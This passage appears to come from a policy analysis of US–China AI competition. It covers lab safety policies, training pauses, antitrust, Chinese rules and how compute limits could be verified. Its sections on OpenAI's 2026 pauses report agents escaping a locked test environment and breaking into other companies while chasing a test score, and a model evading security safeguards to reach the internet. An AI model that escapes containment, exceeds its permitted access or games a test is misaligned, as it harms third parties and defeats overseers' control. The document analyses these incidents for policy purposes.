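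| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

None of these promises covers what is probably the most likely situation, where several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company no longer has to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one. The change was smaller than it looked, because earlier versions of the policy had also let Anthropic revise its commitments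 if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

The clauses don't name China and apply equally to a careless US lab. Anthropic's 2023 policy did mention a rogue state recklessly building AI as a possible reason to loosen its rules, so the worry about foreign rivals predates DeepSeek-R1. Chinese competition matters most to Google DeepMind's clause, because it takes publicly available models into account and the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's tasks. By Google DeepMind's reasoning, a Gemini model with the same skill would therefore add little risk. But this reasoning applies only up to the open model's level, so it doesn't cover a US model that is five months ahead of Chinese ones.

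### Decisions to release sooner

R1 drew an unusually direct response from a US lab. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, within days, but R1 may have had little effect on the timing, because OpenAI had already said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January.

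In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some safety testers less than a week to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper linked the hurry to competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3, and GPT-5.2 came out less than two weeks later. The code red was about improving ChatGPT, and doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any tests.

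OpenAI has hurried in response to both Chinese and American rivals. Some evidence suggests it also cut safety testing, more because of American rivals than Chinese ones, but that evidence comes from one newspaper's sources at one company.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They broke into at least two companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. According to Axios, the agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

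A second incident led to a broader pause. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around OpenAI's security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

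The incidents, rather than competition, can explain why OpenAI stopped. A company whose agents break into other companies' computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them, even if it cares about nothing else. The pauses happened despite Chinese competition. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 five days before the July disclosure, and some analysts thought the American lead had shrunk to weeks.

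The pauses were short, though. The September pause lasted 11 days, less than a tenth of the gap even if Chinese labs were only four months behind. OpenAI therefore had little reason to fear that a Chinese lab would catch up, but the delay probably mattered more in its competition with Anthropic and Google. Competition may also explain why OpenAI's containment was weak enough to allow two escapes in one summer. OpenAI has published the technical causes, but to judge whether competition contributed, outsiders would need to know which security work it had postponed and why.

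### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining for its next generation of models from November to at least January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company would use the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

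Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse, which delayed some launches. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, to safety and security work. It will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

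Amodei described the six-week delay as very substantial because "US frontier AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart". He was comparing Anthropic with its American rivals, although Chinese labs had been central to his earlier arguments about how far the United States could slow down. Google DeepMind had credited AI-assisted self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities the day before. If Chinese labs are four to seven months behind, six weeks is between a fifth and a third of the US lead.

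Anthropic's own policy doesn't seem to have required the delay. On 10 November the company determined that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document from the previous day, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Even if a highly capable model was imminent, the policy would have required a delay only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was about to build one. Amodei's remark about how close the US companies are suggests that it had no such evidence.

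This is the strongest case against the idea that competition always makes labs less careful. Anthropic was among the leaders and had rivals close behind at home and abroad, but it still gave up six weeks. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may value a reputation for caution or fear the cost of an accident. The sacrifice was real, but six weeks is much less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger.

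Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them attracted by one of its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. His evidence is his own experience as an employer, but the mechanism is plausible where labs recruit from the same pool. It would influence Chinese labs much less, since their leading researchers now need permission even to travel abroad.

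### Doubts inside the labs

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In tests, staff had found those models hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

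Anonymous accounts like these don't show how many employees have doubts or what the companies would do without rivals. But they are evidence that labs don't always release whatever they have. Both companies had stronger models than the ones they sold, while Chinese labs were releasing new models every few weeks.

Some of the disagreement has little to do with competitors. According to Lotz, an Axios colleague reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Others strongly dispute this, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. An employee who expects a safe handover might see less reason to slow down even if Anthropic had no competitors.

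### Antitrust law and agreements between labs

If each US lab mainly fears the others, they could agree to slow down together. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break US antitrust law, even when they mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that this could not justify an agreement not to compete. Companies may still lobby the government together, and each may slow down on its own. The labs would therefore take much less legal risk by asking Congress to limit the pace of development than by agreeing on a limit among themselves.

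On 18 September, six days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, the Associated Press reported. The plaintiffs will need to show there was an agreement, and similar public opinions don't prove one. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers may advise executives to avoid the subject.

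Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make clear that labs may share test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour. A broad exemption would be riskier for customers, since large companies could use it to delay products or keep prices high while citing safety as the reason.

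Well before the lawsuit, researchers had worked out how such cooperation might operate. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work if its model fails tests for dangerous abilities. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too, and all of them resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. In one version, the pauses are voluntary and only public pressure enforces them. Agreeing in advance to pause together would still carry more legal risk than deciding separately to pause.

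OpenAI has argued that pacing should not be up to companies. In June 2026, it said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Rules from Congress would solve the antitrust problem, and in July employees of several labs used the "Pacing the Frontier" statement to ask for government help. Until such rules exist, OpenAI's position leaves each lab to decide for itself. American law makes coordination difficult whether or not China is close behind. China matters mainly as an argument against using the time that coordination would provide.

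### What Chinese rules and promises cover

China has had binding national rules for generative AI since August 2023. A company offering such a service to the Chinese public must keep it from producing banned content, including calls to overthrow the socialist system. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also register it and carry out a security assessment. Under the accompanying technical standard, a service should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer.

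Most of the 31 risks in the standard concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights. The standard briefly mentions dangers such as biological weapons and AI that copies itself, but sets no pass mark for them. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese lab can therefore satisfy the regulator without finding out whether its model could help with a cyberattack, and it can test a dangerous model internally without registering it.

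In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. Western companies had made similar promises earlier. The main omission was a requirement for each company to name a level of danger at which it would stop. Zhipu had accepted such a requirement seven months earlier, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside American and other companies at a summit in Seoul.

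In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese plan for severe risks, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross, and it covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. When the laboratory tested recent models from several countries, it found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

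The framework shows that Chinese researchers take these dangers seriously and have methods for testing for them, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other company. DeepSeek's new policy on releasing weights also uses red lines, which is the strongest sign so far that a leading commercial lab has adopted this kind of thinking.

### What Chinese labs publish about severe risks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. Zhipu's absence shows that the company had not published the kind of policy it promised in Seoul. The list dates from 2025, so it leaves out DeepSeek's policy of December 2026.

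Chinese labs do publish some safety work, most of it about refusals and harmful content:

- **DeepSeek** added a safety evaluation to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025. It compared R1 with other models on harmful requests and attempts to trick it into answering. Its new policy on weights goes further by also covering cyberattacks and biological risks.
- **Moonshot** reported in 2025 how well Kimi K2 resisted harmful requests, including disguised ones.
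- **Alibaba** released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that check users' requests and chatbots' answers for unsafe content.
- **Zhipu, ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax and Xiaomi** are all absent from METR's list of developers with policies for severe risks.

Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is less useful when its weights are open, because users can train the refusals away. Removing dangerous training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, makes more sense for an open model, though K3.1 Pro remained very good at hacking.

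Competition could explain some of the gaps. A company short of chips may prefer to use them for the next model rather than for months of tests. Chinese labs compete mostly with one another for Chinese customers, so this pressure need not come from American labs. The law probably explains more. Chinese rules require companies to test for banned content, and companies do. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish plans for catastrophic risk, so American labs would have to publish something even without competition.

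### Ratings of both sides

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is one of the few ratings that cover companies from both countries. A panel of outside experts grades them on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The scores work like American university grades, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The edition of December 2025 gave these results:

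| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | US | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | US | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | China | D- | 0.98 |

The large gap in scores is between the top three companies and the rest, not between the two countries. Zhipu, a Chinese company, scored about the same as xAI and Meta. All the American companies faced the same Chinese competitors, so Chinese competition can't by itself explain why Anthropic scored more than twice as high as Meta. Differences in management, culture and business model must explain much of that gap.

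The index favours companies that publish a lot about themselves. A Chinese lab that passes a regulator's tests in private gets less credit than an American lab that publishes a policy, even if the American lab later rewrites it, as Anthropic did. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and a company openly trying to build it will struggle to score well on existential safety. The grades predate the events of 2026, including OpenAI's pauses and DeepSeek's new policy, so the ranking may have changed.

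### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey of expert opinion on these risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, the 272 participants considered 24 risks and rated the severity of those within their own expertise from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

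Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

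When the experts assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks began higher, at about 21%, and fell only to 12%. The experts may have thought that competition was easier to fix than the dangers it makes worse. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined a reporting rule and another a treaty with China.

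The study can't show which competition worried them, because its definition covers any "AI developers or state-like actors" that release unsafe systems to gain an economic or strategic advantage. That includes a contest between OpenAI and Google as well as one between Washington and Beijing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the many co-authors, thinks only the American side is racing to superintelligence. That view is compatible with the study, because someone can consider competition among American labs very dangerous without believing in a two-sided race.

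Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. The experts could also influence one another between rounds, which may correct misunderstandings but can spread a shared mistake. The survey is good evidence that people who study AI take competition seriously, but weak evidence of how often competition has made a lab less careful.

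### Separating China from rivals at home

A US lab often faces competition from both Chinese and American rivals in the same month, so outsiders can't tell much about the effect of either from a single decision. Testing records would help more if they showed when safety testing began for each release, how long testers had and what the lab left unfinished. If testing became shorter after strong Chinese releases such as R1 and Kimi K3, but not after strong releases from American rivals, Chinese competition would be the likelier cause. There have been enough releases of both kinds to make the comparison, but labs seldom publish the dates of their testing.

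The antitrust suit could produce better evidence if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents. Executives' messages about decisions to hurry or delay a model would probably be more candid than essays written for Congress and the public.

A binding US limit on the pace of AI development would be close to an experiment on which rivalry does more to hold back safety work, because it would remove much of the competition among US labs while leaving the competition with China. If the labs then spent more time on safety, their rivalry with one another had probably been the main obstacle. If they asked for exemptions each time a Chinese lab released a strong model, competition with China would look more important, although a company might also cite China to escape a rule it disliked for other reasons.

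DeepSeek's new policy could face a similar test in China. One of its models may eventually reach the global frontier in hacking or biology, perhaps just after Moonshot or Alibaba has published the weights of a rival model. DeepSeek would then have to document a sufficient safety margin, keep its best model closed while a competitor gained users, or change the policy.

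## What the two governments have agreed and what could be checked

Anthropic has said it would probably join a verified pause if other leading labs did. But no court or regulator has authority over both American and Chinese companies, so a limit covering both would have to come from their governments. Officials from the two countries have discussed AI since 2024. By early December 2026 they had promised to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what anyone trains.

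### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans explained their approach to AI safety and complained about Chinese misuse of the technology. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

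On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the most precise thing the two governments have said together about AI, because it concerns one decision and both of them published it. They gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine. They included no way to check compliance, which would require an inspector to examine the most secret parts of each country's nuclear command system.

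### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with a shared wish for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026), the meeting helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

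That framework turned out to be the trade negotiations. Officials discussed AI during a round of trade talks in the United States the weekend before Xi's visit in September. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now spoke for the United States. Moving AI into the trade talks gives it a regular place in negotiations both presidents care about, and lets negotiators exchange a concession on safety for one on tariffs or chips. It also means a new trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

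Expectations for the Washington summit were low. That morning, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi then called for safeguards at the meeting, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported, so China's position apparently differed somewhat from Trump's description.

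Each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
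| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI | No mention |

The two lists match on substance, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. Only the White House recorded an agreement on terminology, and the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The difference could matter because superintelligence in the older sense doesn't exist yet, so a channel for "SI incidents" might cover nothing, or it might cover any chatbot malfunction.

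Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quickly qualified his support for dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

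### The Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November. The dialogue would cover rapid warnings about serious incidents, how to assess advanced models before deployment, and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

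Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought AI should have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence, which is compatible with his remark about guardrails only if they are very modest.

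The next day Bessent was more specific. In a television interview quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. This covers far more than the Lima statement but is weaker, because "involved" could describe an officer who spends an hour checking one target or one who approves a hundred in a minute. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that as of 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

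China's official account includes neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the "safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". A Xinhua version published within the hour has "security risks" instead. The Chinese word *anquan* means both, which makes negotiating harder. When Americans talk about AI safety, they usually mean accidents and loss of control, while security also covers spies, hackers and, for Beijing, threats to the Communist Party's rule.

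Xi's words about human control are consistent with what Bessent reported, and Beijing has not publicly contradicted him. But an understanding known only from one government's television interviews is easy to forget or deny. The White House doesn't appear to have published a list of AI results from Shenzhen like the one it issued in September. Its release that day, *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), promoted a Fox News interview.

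It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's wording as a reference to the Shenzhen summit itself, and the presidents did discuss AI there. If that conversation was the exchange, the governments kept their promise only minimally. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of officials by early December. They might have held one quietly, but keeping it secret would do little to build confidence, which was the purpose of the dialogue.

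### Chip rules and China's proposed organisation

On 16 November, three days before the summit, the United States further restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. The restrictions may have strengthened Trump's position, since he could offer to relax them, but they also gave Chinese officials reason to suspect that American talk of shared risks was part of an effort to hold China back. The presidents left the dispute unresolved, and a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin the same day produced no agreement on advanced technology either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

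In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. As Chinese officials first described it, the organisation would coordinate rules and technical standards and help poorer countries get access to AI. It would also give Beijing a leading part in writing those rules. Three days before Li's proposal, the White House had promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and it has since asked the G20 not to govern AI.

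China proposed an organisation to spread AI and coordinate rules for it, but the proposal did not include inspectors. Such a body could still publish common testing standards. It is hard to imagine the United States letting an organisation based in Shanghai inspect its data centres, or China accepting one based in Washington. Inspections would more likely happen under a separate agreement in which each country sent its own inspectors to the other.

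### What inspectors could count

Governments can't inspect the pace of AI directly, so they would have to limit something measurable that it depends on. The best candidates are chips, electricity and large training runs.

Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, so inspectors could compare a country's declared stock with what manufacturers had made and sold. But even small errors would matter: if a register omitted 1% of Nvidia's output for 2026, 60,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough for one of the largest data centres of two or three years ago.

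Electricity use is harder to hide, because satellites can photograph a large data centre's power lines and cooling equipment. But these photographs give only a rough idea of what is inside. The upper end of Cottier and Bye's estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia was nearly four times the lower end, so satellites couldn't show whether a site like that was 20% over a limit.

A training run is easiest to describe by the total number of calculations it needs. The time it takes is

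time = C / (n × s × u)

- C is the total number of calculations.
- n is the number of chips.
- s is each chip's top speed, about 10¹⁵ calculations per second for an H100.
- u is the share of that speed that the developer achieves in practice, often about 0.4.

California's law on frontier developers applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The next table shows how long a training run of that size would take. The last column uses Amodei's estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year.

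| Number of H100s | Time for 10²⁶ calculations | Time to reach the same ability two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 6 months |

A rule against runs of this size would be fairly easy to enforce today, because finishing one within a few months takes tens of thousands of chips in one place. After two years of better methods, a developer could get the same result from a cluster that fits in an office building. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would subject more universities and ordinary businesses to inspection.

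The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposes strict limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Training DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took more than three times the proposed limit on calculations. Rules this strict would give inspectors a wide margin for error, but inspectors would also have to monitor many people who posed no danger, a tradeoff the institute accepts.

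### How an inspection could work

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. Five use information a government can gather without permission from the country being checked: satellite images, energy use, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three require access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two rely on the chips themselves, which would report their location or what they are doing.

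Each country could compare the other's declared data centres and chips with its own intelligence, and send inspectors where the two disagreed. Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips is breaking the rules and inspectors check n at random, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of a country's declared chips are in breach, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the country has declared a hundred thousand chips or ten million. This method can't detect undeclared chips, because inspectors can only sample from the declared ones.

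Export controls have made a limit on training runs harder to check. Smugglers may have moved about 150,000 advanced chips through Malaysia alone, and China's government may not know where they all are. If the chips were as fast as H100s and someone gathered them in one place, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ calculations in about three weeks. The government might agree to a limit in good faith, declare every chip it knew about, and still leave out enough for a large run.

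Inspectors also have to find out what the declared chips have been doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they hold, and that developers keep a record of each training run. An inspector could take the fingerprints from some chips, ask the developer which run they came from, and repeat short parts of that run to see whether they produce the same weights. A developer could not easily fake this record, because the repeated training would have to reproduce the fingerprints already stored on the chips.

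This requires each country to trust the chips, and China has reason not to trust Nvidia's. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected security risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed tracking the location of exported chips. The United States would likewise distrust reports from a Huawei chip. Inspectors could instead attach monitoring devices that engineers from both countries had built and examined together.

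*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check on thousands of high-end chips without exposing confidential work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat all six at once. But many of the devices don't exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attempt to fool them. The two governments could start using satellites and site visits soon, but checks on what the chips compute would take years of engineering.

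### What would escape a count

Better algorithms are the most serious gap in verification, because they can't be photographed. Limits on compute would slow their discovery, but each new algorithm would make the remaining chips more dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore proposes restricting some AI research as well as training. Enforcing that would mean policing scientists' work, which an honest government could struggle to do even within its own country.

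Once a model's weights are published, no one can recall them. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, and anyone may already have a copy. Its three trillion parameters would take up about three terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a single disk. Even if an agreement stopped the next model, people could keep adapting this one with far fewer chips than Moonshot needed to train it.

Models also do better when they spend longer on a problem, as Claude Opus 5.5 does at its higher effort settings. A country that stopped training new models could keep improving performance by giving existing ones more computing time.

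Training is also becoming hard to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which look much like answers to customers. AI agents doing research for their own developer also look like agents working for paying customers. An agreement against automated AI research, which Amodei most wants to slow down, would therefore need closer inspection than a cap on the number of chips.

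### The missile factory at Votkinsk

Anthropic has cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent. Verifying compliance with it involved a problem similar to telling allowed computing from forbidden computing. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20, also made the SS-25, and one stage of the SS-25 looked very similar from the outside to a stage of the SS-20.

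American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gate. They measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-rayed part of their contents. This let the inspectors confirm that no SS-20s were leaving, but did not teach them how to build an SS-25. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a rocket motor plant in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

The equivalent for AI would be a device on the cables between groups of chips. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than serving customers does. Inspectors could limit the capacity of the cables without seeing anyone's model or customers. But developers are learning to train across more loosely connected sites, so the limit would need regular revision.

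The comparison is also discouraging in some ways. An idle data centre can restart in an afternoon, whereas a destroyed missile takes months to replace. Missiles had to leave the factory through a gate that inspectors could watch, but a finished model can leave on a disk or through a network connection. Inspections at Votkinsk ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. By the American account, Russia began testing a forbidden missile later that decade. American intelligence detected the tests without inspectors, and the United States accused Russia publicly in 2014. The accusations did not reverse the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. A five-year dispute over a hidden training run would last far longer than the lead at stake.

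### What each country would gain or lose

Each country tends to see the other as the obstacle, according to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). They disagree partly because one is the leader and the other the follower.

As the leader, the United States could gain a good deal from a limit. A limit would reduce the chance that an American lab lost control of a model, and a freeze at present levels would preserve the American advantage in chips. But a president who sees AI as a contest, as Trump does, will see a limit as giving up a victory. American officials would also worry that inspectors might steal the labs' methods or learn about the military's use of AI. The United States would have the most to lose if China cheated successfully.

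China has more reason than the US to fear an unlimited race, since it is more likely to come second. A pause would give Huawei time to improve its chips, and the Communist Party dislikes anything it can't control. But a freeze could make China's second place permanent. Washington would also learn from accurate chip declarations how many smuggled or rented chips Chinese labs depended on, and could use that information to tighten export controls. Beijing would probably refuse to declare its chips unless Washington promised not to do this, and it would have little reason to trust the promise.

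If China took the lead, many of these positions would reverse. Americans would object to a freeze that kept them second, and Chinese officials would support it. An agreement that both governments could accept whichever was ahead would be more durable, but it would probably have to let the follower catch up part of the way. Salib's suggestion that Washington trade away its power to slow Chinese AI would do this, but it is also the part that an American president would find hardest to defend at home.

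The unit used to set a cap on computing would affect which country benefits. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses more than twice as much electricity per calculation as Nvidia's comparable system. Wenger would limit data centres by their electricity use, but under an equal cap the United States could do more computing than China. An equal cap on the number of chips would have a similar effect because Nvidia's are faster. An equal cap on calculations would be fairer to China, but inspectors would have to agree on how to rate dozens of different chips.

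### Steps that need little trust and steps that need a lot

The two governments can take smaller steps without settling any of this. The best measure of the trust a step needs is how much a country would lose if the other broke its word.

| Step | What each country reveals | What it loses if the other cheats | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | That something has gone wrong | Little, since it gets no warning now | Agreed in September, with no public definition of an incident |
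| Shared testing methods | How it tests models | Little | On Bessent's agenda for the dialogue |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Nothing | Possibly a great deal in a war | Announced by Bessent, absent from China's account |
| Lists of large data centres and chips | Their size and location | Some security, if only one list is honest | No agreement |
| A cap on new data centres | Access for inspectors | Ground that could take a year or more to recover | Proposed by Wenger and others |
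| Limits on training and automated research | Records of what its chips compute | Possibly the lead itself | No agreement, and much of the technology is unbuilt |

An incident channel would be useful in a case like July's, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies' computers. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank's systems, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. US officials could have called quickly to explain what the agents were and how to stop them. Chinese officials might not have believed the explanation, but they would at least have had another possibility to check before retaliating.

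The channel will help only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Regular test calls, named officials on duty and a list of events that require a call would help create that habit. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar list for AI could begin with a model that copies itself outside its developer's control or breaks into a system in the other country.

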